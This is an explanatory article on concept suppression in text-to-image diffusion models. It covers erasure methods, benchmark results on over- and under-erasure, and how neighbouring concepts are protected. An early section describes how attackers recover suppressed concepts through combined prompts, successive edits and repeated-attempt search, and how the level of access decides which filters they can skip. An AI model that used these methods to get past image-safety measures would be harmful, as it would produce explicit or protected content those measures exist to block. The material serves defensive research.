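# Concept suppression in text-to-image models against multi-prompt attacks

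## What is concept suppression, and what is a multi-prompt attack?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, and the trained models can usually depict many things their developers would rather they did not. Concept suppression is any change to a model, or to the software around it, that aims to stop it from depicting a target concept, which may be an object, style, person or kind of content. Researchers also call this concept erasure, unlearning or inhibition. A multi-prompt attack uses more than one prompt to try to make the model depict the target concept despite the suppression.

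Different groups want different concepts suppressed. A company that runs a public image service may want no explicit images, partly because users can get them without asking. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, gave Stable Diffusion, an openly published image model, ambiguous prompts that each named one of 50 countries and nothing sexual. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. Private individuals and celebrities may want to stop models from reproducing their likenesses, and studios and artists may want the same for protected characters and personal styles. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, cite a lawsuit that arose from several artists' copyright concerns about Stable Diffusion.

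Machine unlearning in the strict sense removes the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a request under privacy law (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). Concept suppression instead targets the concept itself, because nobody can list the training images that taught a model what nudity or a painter's style looks like.

Suppose a developer wants a model that no longer draws zebras. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, give a compact definition of success. Let $\phi_c(y)$ equal 1 if the image $y$ shows the concept $c$, and 0 if it does not. The concept risk of the modified model $M'$ is then

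$$R_P(M') = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\,[\phi_c(M'(p))],$$

which is the probability that a prompt $p$, drawn from some distribution of prompts $P$, yields a zebra. The developer wants this risk near zero for prompts that used to yield zebras. The developer also wants everything else to stay as it was, including neighbouring concepts such as horses and donkeys; this second property is specificity. The two aims conflict, since a heavy-handed edit damages horses and a cautious one leaves gaps. Note also that the risk depends on $P$. A developer measures it on some list of prompts, and an attacker has no reason to stick to that list.

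### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. The model has three components. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers with one block for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In Stable Diffusion, this encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The denoising network, a type of neural network called a U-Net, sits between the text encoder and the autoencoder.

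To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a training image, add random noise to it, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well from the noisy latent and the caption. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise, then predicts the noise and removes a little of it at each of tens or hundreds of steps. The decoder then expands the final latent into a picture. The prompt affects the picture only by shifting the noise prediction at each step.

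That influence enters through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, one for each position in it. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, one key and one value per token, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of position and token, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. With the prompt "a zebra in a field", a position where an animal is taking shape will put most of its weight on "zebra" and so receive mostly that token's value.

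Other layers of the U-Net have no such direct link to the words. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images generated from different prompts. They found that the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car". Cutting the link between a word and the image can therefore leave intact much of what the network encodes about the object.

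Most systems also amplify the effect of the prompt, with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the developer randomly replaces some captions with an empty one, so that a single network can predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the system makes both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

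Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding of the prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction of the network with weights $\theta$, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the prediction that the system actually uses, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The difference in brackets, multiplied by $s$, is the guidance, which is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction at this denoising step. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Scales above 1 are used to go past that prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$ equal to $s - 1$. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), a higher scale makes images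 match the prompt better and resemble each other more.

This formula matters for suppression because it is a sum, so it can take more terms. A defender can subtract a push towards something unwanted, and an attacker who controls the calculation can add pushes from several prompts.

### Where suppression can act

The earliest opportunity to suppress a concept is in the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on images from which they had filtered explicit material, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 prompts through this version and the older 1.4, using a standard set that Schramowski and colleagues had drawn from real users' prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half. Even this reduction is hard to attribute to the filtering alone,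 because retraining takes too much compute to test one change in the data at a time.

A prompt filter can block or rewrite a request before generation starts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes systems that use a language model to do either. Such a filter checks the wording of a prompt, so a paraphrase may pass where the concept's name would not.

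The developer can also suppress the concept in the text encoder, by retraining it so that "zebra" yields nearly the same text embedding as an anchor concept, such as "horse". The anchor is the harmless concept that the model should move towards when someone requests the target. Farashah and colleagues use this method and leave the denoising network unchanged.

A developer can also edit the weights of the denoising network. In an early method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Gandikota and colleagues trained the network until its prediction for the target's name matched the original network's prediction steered away from the target, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the steering. Training took 1,000 steps and needed only a short text description of the concept, with no new images. Later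 that year, some of the same researchers replaced the training with a formula that gives the new weights directly (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*).

Modifying guidance is a way to suppress a concept without changing any weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, has the network make a third noise prediction at each step, from a written description of the unwanted content. It uses this prediction to compute a correction $\gamma$, which it subtracts inside the brackets of the guidance formula: $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma]$. The correction is zero wherever the prompt would not steer the image towards the unwanted content, which is meant to keep harmless images close to what they would have been.

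The output filter comes last. It is an image classifier that withholds a finished picture, and Stable Diffusion shipped with one. Schramowski and colleagues tested an image-generation website with examples they knew this filter would withhold, and the site still produced the images.

The protection each measure offers depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access, such as a customer of an online service, has only its inputs and outputs. An attacker who runs a private copy can skip the code for the prompt filter, the output filter and the correction to the guidance. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker can also leave out learned modules that developers attach to an otherwise unchanged model. A changed text encoder is only somewhat safer,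 because the attacker can put the original back. Edits to the denoising network stay in place, which has been the main argument for them.

The unedited weights of Stable Diffusion are public, so nobody who wants a forbidden image from it needs to attack an edited copy. White-box tests on edited copies are best read as a stand-in for cases where a developer publishes only the edited weights. On a closed service, the attacker cannot remove the filters, which may provide much of the protection. Some attacks fall between these two kinds of access. Kim and Qi list several that optimise prompts against a publicly downloadable text encoder, without using the denoising network.

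### Three forms of multi-prompt attack

Most of these measures deal with one prompt and one image at a time. There are three main ways to exploit that.

In a combined-prompt attack, several prompts steer the same image together. To get a zebra, an attacker could use one prompt for a horse and another for black and white stripes, and add the guidance from both at every denoising step. Neither prompt names the target, so an edit tied to the word "zebra" may have nothing to act on, and a filter that checks each prompt separately finds only a horse and a pattern. The attacker needs control over the denoising loop, which in practice means white-box access to a private copy of the model, but doesn't need to change the model's weights or compute anything from them beyond the usual predictions. A black-box service is vulnerable only to the extent that it lets users combine separately weighted prompts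 for one image.

A successive-prompt attack produces a suppressed concept over several requests, each of which builds on the last picture. To get a zebra, for example, the user asks for a horse in a field, then for a white coat, then for dark stripes. Each request is innocent on its own, so a prompt filter that examines only the newest one finds nothing to block. An output filter might still catch the final picture if it recognises zebras regardless of the prompts that produced them. The attacker needs only black-box access, but the service must carry the image or the conversation over from one request to the next.

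In repeated-attempt search, an attacker tries many times to reach the same goal, using earlier results to guide each new attempt. For example, the attacker asks for a zebra, looks at the image, changes the wording, and keeps whichever version came closest. Every attempt is a complete request, and most of them may fail. A defence that rarely fails on a single attempt can still fail over many. If it lets through 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, then 100 of them produce at least one zebra with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts should do better than that. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is stated as per attempt or per goal. Black-box access is enough for this search if the attacker can see the results. White-box access makes it much more efficient, because the attacker can calculate which change to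 a prompt would bring the image nearer to the target.

An attacker can mix the three forms, for example by searching for a good sequence of edits or a good pair of prompts to combine. Each form is more dangerous when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know or learn the defence and change their method to suit it.

### Old test models and current services

Much of the research on suppression still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version on which Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD in 2023. In 2026, Farashah and colleagues compared their method with ten earlier ones on that model, but with only two on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, because most training-based methods do not apply to it. Using the same model makes results comparable across years of papers, but the findings may depend on a design that developers have since moved away from.

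Newer models differ from the older design in the parts that suppression methods edit. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, another recent model, replace the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image share the same attention layers, so the prompt no longer enters through separate cross-attention. Autoregressive generators differ even more. They produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and each token depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models typically rely on a large language model to interpret the prompt, so the weights that matter for a concept lie in the language model's core and are closely entangled with other meanings. Each method therefore needs to be tested on the newer models to see whether the gains that researchers report on the older design carry over.

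People also use image generators differently now. According to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, the September 2026 version of OpenAI's image tool lets users adjust a picture over several turns with fewer unwanted changes to earlier edits. Its successor followed on November 4, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts total use at 4 billion images a week across the company's products. Each request in this kind of editing includes an existing picture as well as new words. The usual test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no earlier picture. The model generates one image from one prompt, and a classifier checks that image for the zebra.

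## How far does suppressing a named concept reach?

A developer usually specifies a target concept by typing its name, but the name alone doesn't determine which images the model should stop producing. An edit aimed at "car" suppresses too little if the model still draws automobiles and red cars, and too much if it stops drawing buses. Most methods that researchers have tested make both mistakes at once.

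### What should disappear and what should stay

Suppose the target is "car". Synonyms and associated names, such as "automobile" or a carmaker's name, produce pictures of cars, so suppression should cover them too, along with descriptions of a car that never use the word.

Suppressing a concept should also suppress its subclasses. A model should not generate taxis when the target is "car", or cars when the target is "vehicle". But suppressing "car" should not affect other vehicles.

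Siblings are different members of the same class, like car and bus. A model that suppresses "car" should still be able to generate a bus, even though both have wheels and windows and appear on roads.

Combinations of an object and an attribute need more care. If the target is "car", the model should not draw a red car, because a red car is a car, but it should keep the colour red and still draw a red bus. If the target is only "red car", the model should still draw blue cars and red buses. If someone asks for a red car and a bench, the model should leave out the car without making the bench red.

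How far suppression should reach depends partly on what the developer wants. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a fault if a model that has unlearned Mickey Mouse can no longer draw Minnie Mouse. But a studio that owns both characters might want both suppressed.

### Why one edit errs in both directions

A simplified edit shows how this happens. Let $e$ be the text embedding of the target and $x$ that of another word, each treated as a single vector of length 1. The edit removes from every embedding whatever lies along the target's direction:

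$$x' = x - (e \cdot x)\,e.$$

The product $e \cdot x$ is the cosine similarity of the two words, and what remains of $x$ has length $\sqrt{1-(e \cdot x)^2}$. A word with similarity 0.9 keeps about 44% of its length, while a word with similarity 0.3 keeps 95%. The length depends only on similarity, not on whether $x$ is a synonym or a sibling of the suppressed concept, so a close sibling is weakened while a distant synonym or subclass stays largely intact. Real methods are more elaborate, and many protect a list of other concepts, but their results show much the same pattern.

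Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, measured how often suppressed objects still appear when the prompt is worded differently. They suppressed 79 everyday objects, one at a time, and prompted the models with each object's name, with synonyms, and with descriptions that avoided the name. After suppression with a method called MACE, the object appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt gave its name, down from 94.3% with the original model. The rate fell from 59.1% to 9.5% with a synonym, and from 76.8% to 29.5% with a long description. With long descriptions, the object therefore still appeared more than a third as often as before.

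The same models had trouble drawing objects similar to the suppressed one. For example, they had difficulty with motorbikes after bicycles were suppressed. Before suppression, Stable Diffusion drew similar objects and randomly chosen other objects equally well, at about 94%. After MACE, the figures were 79.4% for similar objects and 91.6% for random ones.

### The side-effects study

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested subclasses, siblings and attributes together in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They arranged the same 79 objects under 11 superclasses, such as vehicle, animal and kitchen. They then placed combinations of three sizes, three colours and three materials under each object. Any attribute can also be omitted, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056.

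For each target, the erase set contains the target and everything below it in this tree, and the preserve set contains everything else. Target accuracy is the share of images in which a concept from the erase set still appears, so it should be low. Preserve accuracy is the same measure for the preserve set and should be high. The tree does not include synonyms, so the study does not cover them.

The researchers applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of them, ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), appeared in the previous section. RECE computes new weights from a formula, as UCE does, and MACE combines a formula with training. SPM trains a small add-on module. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the target back. Each model produced four images per prompt, or 20,224 in all. The researchers checked the images with CLIP and three models that answer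 questions about pictures. The table gives the CLIP results as percentages of images.

| Model | Erase set still drawn | Preserve set still drawn | Vehicles still drawn after suppressing "vehicle" | Target's attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 94.2 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 95.4 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 91.6 | 58.9 |
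| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 94.8 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 94.0 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 93.2 | 60.0 |

Even with the best method, concepts in the erase set still appeared in almost a quarter of images. Saha and colleagues also plotted accuracy against distance from the target, measured both by CLIP text-embedding similarity and by the number of words that differ between two prompts. Suppression worked on the target and its closest combinations but weakened with distance. In one example, four edited models no longer drew "a bird" but still drew "a red bird".

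Among the concepts the models were meant to preserve, those closest to the target degraded most. After suppression of "cup", cups appeared in under 10% of images, but the rate for wine glasses also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 47%. After suppression of "blue couch", the models also lost the ability to generate blue chairs.

Suppression worked worst for superclasses. The researchers suppressed a word such as "vehicle" and then asked for cars, buses and their combinations with attributes. In seven of the 11 superclasses (vehicle, outdoor, animal, sports, food, furniture and appliance), every method left the superclass visible in more than 80% of images. The paper's text gives this count as six in one place and eight in another. The lowest rates, for kitchen and indoor objects, were between 57% and 66%.

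The unedited model scored 95.7% for vehicles, so the edits changed the rate by about four points at best. In effect, they suppressed the word "vehicle" but not the model's ability to generate vehicles. A developer could instead suppress each subclass by name, but would have to list every one.

Whether such edits are made together or one after another can matter too. Saha and colleagues suppressed all 63 attribute combinations of "couch" and then prompted the models for a plain couch. When they suppressed the combinations together, the models still drew couches. Suppressing them one after another worked much better, although two of the four methods still produced something couch-like.

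Attribute leakage occurs when a suppressed object's attribute transfers to something else in the picture. The test prompts gave the suppressed object an attribute and named a second object without one. When "bench" was suppressed, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The attention maps for "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

Leakage also happens without suppression. The unedited model put the attribute on the second object in 35.0% of images, and the edited models did so in 52.1% to 61.1%, a rise of 17.13 to 26.08 percentage points. Size had the highest leakage rates, but the unedited model already leaked it in 55.3% of images, and whether a donut counts as "large" is a matter of judgement. The evidence for colour is clearer, with leakage rising from 20.4% of images before suppression to between 45% and 50% after it.

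It is less certain how much the preserve set is damaged. In the table, UCE keeps 66.9% of it, while Wei and colleagues found that UCE kept 93.4% of randomly chosen objects on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The gap may be partly because Saha and colleagues used many more prompts with attributes, and some of their targets were combinations, such as "blue couch". In both studies, concepts similar to the target were damaged more than dissimilar ones.

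### Earlier evidence of over-erasure

In 2024, Moon and colleagues measured how suppressing a concept damages closely related ones. They tested seven suppression methods on 33 targets, including cartoon characters, celebrities and artists' styles. For each target, they picked the 100 words from WordNet, a lexical database, that CLIP scored as closest to it. They generated ten images for each word and counted how many showed what the word described.

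The original model drew these words correctly in 59.2% of images. The figure was 53.5% for UCE, 52.8% for a fine-tuning method called AC and 50.2% for Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), while the other four methods ranged from 13.1% to 31.6%. UCE, AC and SLD were more specific but suppressed the target less, leaving it in 22.8% to 30.1% of images, against 8.6% to 17.3% for the other four.

One of the suppressed concepts was Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images. With Pikachu suppressed, the count fell to between one and six, depending on the method. Suppression also degraded lemons and yellow birds, and MACE drew bananas in the wrong colour. Ten images per word is a small sample, but the losses occurred with all seven methods. Moon and colleagues concluded that suppression affects whatever lies close to the target in CLIP's embedding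 space.

Developers can try to protect neighbouring concepts by giving the suppression method a list of them to preserve. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, suppressed "cat" while adding tiger, panther and other look-alikes to the list one at a time. Images of the look-alikes improved, though not to their original quality, and the model gradually began generating cats again.

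### Suppression through guidance

The methods that damaged sibling concepts most in these tests change the model's weights. Guidance methods such as SLD act while the image is being generated, so they could in principle intervene only when the image is moving towards the target concept. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) presents TraSCE, a method built on this idea.

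Let $\epsilon_c$, $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the noise predictions for the user's prompt, the target's name and the empty prompt. Ordinary negative prompting replaces $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with $\epsilon_n$ in the guidance formula, which gives $\epsilon_n + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$, where $s$ is the guidance scale. This fails when the prompt describes the target in other words, because $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_n$ are then nearly equal and the formula reduces to roughly $\epsilon_n$, the prediction for the target itself. TraSCE uses $\epsilon_\varnothing + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$ instead, which in the same case reduces to roughly $\epsilon_\varnothing$, so the model generates an image as if it had no prompt.

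TraSCE also adjusts the latent at each denoising step to bring $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_n$ closer together, which pushes the result towards that neutral fallback. It scales the adjustment by $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two predictions and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the scaling factor falls as $\delta$ grows. If the target is "koala" and the user asks for a sloth, the predictions should differ enough for the adjustment to be negligible.

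Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with SLD and with SAFREE, which filters the target concept's directions out of the text embedding. With "koala" suppressed, all three methods removed the koala when the prompt asked for one. When the prompt asked for a sloth in a bow tie, SLD and SAFREE distorted the sloth, while TraSCE stayed close to the original model's picture. The results were similar for the moon when "Sun" was suppressed.

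This comparison rests on a few example images, and the paper's own measurements on objects are less favourable. Jain and colleagues suppressed each of ten object classes in turn, such as church, parachute and golf ball, and checked the other nine. TraSCE cut recognition of the target class to 0.06%, but average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%, even though most of the classes are not closely related. With UCE, accuracy on the other nine was 79.8%.

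Ordinary negative prompting did about as badly, at 56.9%. That suggests the subtraction of $\epsilon_n$ causes most of the damage, since TraSCE applies it to every prompt and scales only the extra adjustment by distance. The sloth pictures show that guidance can leave a neighbouring concept intact, but they aren't good evidence that it usually does.

### Three kinds of closeness

All these studies report damage to neighbouring concepts, but they choose the neighbours differently. Saha and colleagues used a tree of classes and text embeddings, and Moon and colleagues used CLIP scores. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the five concepts most similar to each target. Amara and colleagues kept separate lists for look-alikes, artists with similar styles, members of the same class, and pairs that people mention together, such as sun and moon. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via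 Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) defines related concepts as those "semantically or visually similar" to the target, grouping the two kinds of similarity together.

Two concepts can be close in meaning, in text embedding or in appearance. These often go together, as with cup and wine glass, but not always. Bananas and Pikachu are only slightly related in meaning, yet CLIP places them near each other, probably because both are yellow. In the tree that Saha and colleagues used, a fire hydrant and a bench are siblings under "outdoor", though they look nothing alike.

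Suppressing a concept can damage others that look similar, even when they differ in meaning. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) suppressed "gun" with several methods and then asked for cameras, which can have a similar outline. The original model drew cameras correctly 92.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with UCE, which works from text alone, and to 39.7% with Co-Erasing, which also learns from reference pictures of the target. Text-based methods can cause large losses too. When UCE suppressed "tench", a freshwater fish, accuracy on goldfish fell from 98.2% to 59.6%.

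A method's specificity depends on which neighbouring concepts the test includes. UCE kept about 90% of the original model's accuracy on the words that Moon and colleagues chose, but about 61% on goldfish. The targets and test procedures also differ, so the definition of a neighbour is only one possible reason for the gap.

Some methods combine the definitions. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, shortlist neighbours by text embedding and then rank them by visual similarity to the target. Better measures of closeness can find more of the concepts at risk, but a developer still has to decide which of them to suppress. "Automobile" and "bus" are both close to "car", but a developer suppressing "car" should also suppress "automobile" and keep "bus".

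## How do methods find and suppress neighbouring concepts?

After deciding which neighbouring concepts to suppress, a developer must still find the words and images that bring the target back, and preserve the other nearby concepts. Most early methods edited the model's response to the target's name and did little about its neighbours.

### RealEra: sampling around the target

A model that no longer draws an airplane when asked for one may still draw one when the prompt names a particular aircraft. Liu, An and colleagues (2024) named this problem "concept residue" in *RealEra*. Because nobody can list every aircraft name, RealEra adds random perturbations to the target's text embedding $e$, on the assumption that associated concepts lie near $e$.

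To make a perturbation, the algorithm draws a vector $v$ from the standard normal distribution and computes the unit vector that points from $e$ towards it, $\hat{v} = (v-e)/\lVert v-e\rVert$. It then draws a length $r$ uniformly between 0 and a limit $D_1$, and sets $\eta = r\hat{v}$. The new point is $e+\eta$. The limit $D_1$ keeps this point close to $e$ in distance, and a further check keeps it close in direction:

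$$S_2 \le \cos(e,\, e+\eta) \le S_1.$$

Points above $S_1$ are almost the same as $e$ and would add little, while points below $S_2$ are too far from it. The algorithm repeats this until it has $M$ points, and the edit then sends each one to the anchor as a further target. Liu and colleagues found that sending many points to a single anchor damaged the model's images, so they send each one to a slightly different random point near the anchor.

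An edit that moves everything around "car" will probably move "bus" too. RealEra therefore samples $N$ more points farther out, at distances between $D_1$ and a larger limit $D_2$ and with a cosine below $S_2$. It requires the edit to leave these points in place.

Both groups of points enter a closed-form edit, meaning that a formula gives the new weights directly. The cross-attention layers compute keys and values by multiplying text embeddings by two matrices. RealEra replaces each original matrix $W_0$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

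$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W e_i - W_0 e_i^{*} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W e_j - W_0 e_j \rVert^2.$$

$E$ contains the target and its sampled neighbours, and $e_i^{*}$ is the anchor point for $e_i$. $P$ contains the embeddings to preserve, and $\lambda$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, is the weight on preserving them. The first sum makes the network respond to the target as it used to respond to the anchor, and the second keeps its other responses unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

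$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_{i} e_i^{*}e_i^{T} + \lambda\sum_{j} e_j e_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i} e_i e_i^{T} + \lambda\sum_{j} e_j e_j^{T}\Big)^{-1},$$

provided that the last matrix has an inverse. UCE uses the same kind of formula. RealEra differs mainly in what it puts into $E$ and $P$.

The formula usually reduces the errors without removing them, and it corrects only keys and values. A second stage therefore trains the noise predictions directly. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction $BA$ to add to it, the product of two thin matrices with few entries. On odd training steps, the network learns to predict for the target's prompt the noise that the original network predicts for the anchor's prompt. On even steps, it does the same with a newly sampled neighbour in place of the target, and learns to keep its original prediction for a newly sampled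 outer point. A developer can add $BA$ to the weights before publishing them, so an attacker with a private copy cannot simply leave it out.

### What the neighbours and the outer points contribute

Liu and colleagues tested RealEra on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set for testing image classifiers. They suppressed one class at a time and used CLIP to check whether the images showed the class described in the prompt. The table gives the averages over the ten targets, in percent.

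| Model | Target, by name | Target, by synonym | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |
| RealEra | 5.71 | 8.37 | 95.91 |

RealEra improves modestly on MACE, by two to three points for the target and its synonyms, but loses about a point and a half on the other classes. Those classes are an easy test of preservation, since most of them (a frog, a ship) look nothing like the target. The loss is clearer with celebrities, where every concept to preserve is of the same kind as the target. A face classifier recognised other celebrities in 90.6% to 92.1% of images after RealEra, against 95.5% to 97.0% after MACE.

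The averages don't show what each component does. For that, Liu and colleagues suppressed "automobile" four times, adding one component at a time.

| Version | Automobile, by name | By synonym | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit only | 3.42 | 22.68 | 98.85 |
| + noise training | 3.41 | 22.20 | 98.87 |
| + sampled neighbours | 1.90 | 3.18 | 88.21 |
| + fixed outer points | 1.93 | 4.82 | 97.54 |

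For this target, the training stage achieves almost nothing without neighbours. Adding them cuts the synonym score from 22.20% to 3.18%, but accuracy on the other classes drops by more than ten percentage points. Fixing the outer points recovers most of that loss and raises the synonym score by less than two percentage points.

This result covers only one target, and its baseline is uncertain because the paper reports the unedited model's score on automobile synonyms as 75.91% in one table and 92.65% in another. The synonyms came from a short fixed list. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker, who could try synonyms outside that list.

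### Why protecting a neighbour can bring the target back

In principle, a method can suppress some neighbours and protect others, because they have different embeddings. If no embedding in $E$ or $P$ is a linear combination of the others, some matrix $W$ makes every term in the formula zero. However, such a matrix may have unwanted effects on words that are on neither list.

Suppose each word's embedding is a single vector of length 1, and the edit changes the network's response to a word $x$ by $(w \cdot x)\,d$, where $d$ is the full change that takes "car" to its anchor. If $e$ is the embedding of "car", then $w \cdot e$ must equal 1. If that is the only requirement, the shortest $w$ is $e$ itself, and each word receives a share of the change equal to its similarity to "car". If "automobile" has a similarity of 0.8 to "car" and "bus" has a similarity of 0.9, "automobile" receives 80% of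 the change, which suppresses it fairly well, and "bus" receives 90%, which ruins it.

Now require that "bus" stay fixed, so $w \cdot p = 0$. With $c = e \cdot p$, the shortest solution becomes

$$w = \frac{e - c\,p}{1-c^2}.$$

If "automobile" also has a similarity of 0.8 to "bus", its share of the change is $(0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.8)/0.19$, or about 42%. Protecting "bus" nearly halves the effect on the synonym. It also makes the vector $w$ about 2.3 times as long, so some unlisted words may change more than they would have without the protection.

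The similarities are invented, but published results follow much the same pattern. The synonym score in RealEra's ablation rose again when the outer points were fixed, and cats returned as Amara and colleagues protected more look-alikes. Adding "automobile" to $E$ would solve the problem in the example. How well developers can protect harmless neighbours therefore depends partly on how many of the unwanted ones they have found.

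RealEra looks for neighbouring concepts by sampling points at random. A sampled point may not correspond to any word, and the sampling does not favour the directions in which real synonyms lie. Later methods take neighbours from language, images or the network's own activity.

### Diverse prompts and clustered prototypes

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace the target's name with prompts that place the target in different scenes, a technique they call Diversified Unlearning. To suppress zebras, a developer would map "a zebra drinking at a river" to "a horse drinking at a river", and do the same for the other prompts. A language model writes the prompts, and Pham and colleagues keep only those from which the unedited model reliably draws the target. They add the technique to existing methods, mostly with 20 prompt sets per target.

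It works directly for methods that train on noise predictions, such as ESD. For methods that edit cross-attention weights, it suppresses too much, because the embedding of the whole prompt also encodes the river and the drinking. For these methods, Pham and colleagues change only the tokens of the target's name, mixing 99.9% of the original embedding with 0.1% of the embeddings of context concepts. Larger shares badly damaged other concepts. With 10% instead of 0.1%, the score for preserved celebrities fell from 24.40 to 13.10.

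The researchers suppressed ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate, as a percentage, how closely the images resembled the people named. Adding the technique to ESD cut the resemblance to the suppressed celebrities from 11.78 to 5.50 and raised the score for other celebrities from 31.68 to 46.15. Adding it to UCE cut the resemblance to the suppressed celebrities from 4.48 to 2.83, but also lowered the score for other celebrities from 31.42 to 24.40. When the target was Mario, a video-game character, adding the technique to UCE made him more recognisable, raising his score from 21.78 to 26.58. The technique helps most of the methods tested, though less consistently than the paper's summary suggests.

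Pham and colleagues also tried three existing attacks on a method called AP, with and without the add-on. The add-on lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which optimises the wording of prompts, from 46%–54% to 39%–41% (apparently measured per prompt). Against an attack that recovers celebrities by adding noise during generation, it lowered the resemblance score from 39.63 to 14.94. The add-on helped least against prompts that described Mario without naming him, where the score fell from 38.13 to 33.75. This is probably because every training prompt contains the target's name, so the prompts vary the scene but not how they refer to the target.

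No single name or direction covers a broad concept such as violence, which includes scenes as visually different as a riot and a gunfight. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, look for these separate forms in the model's own images. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept and pair each with a version that omits only the concept. They generate four images from each prompt, using the same random seeds for both versions, and convert the images into CLIP embeddings. The differences between the paired embeddings show what the concept added.

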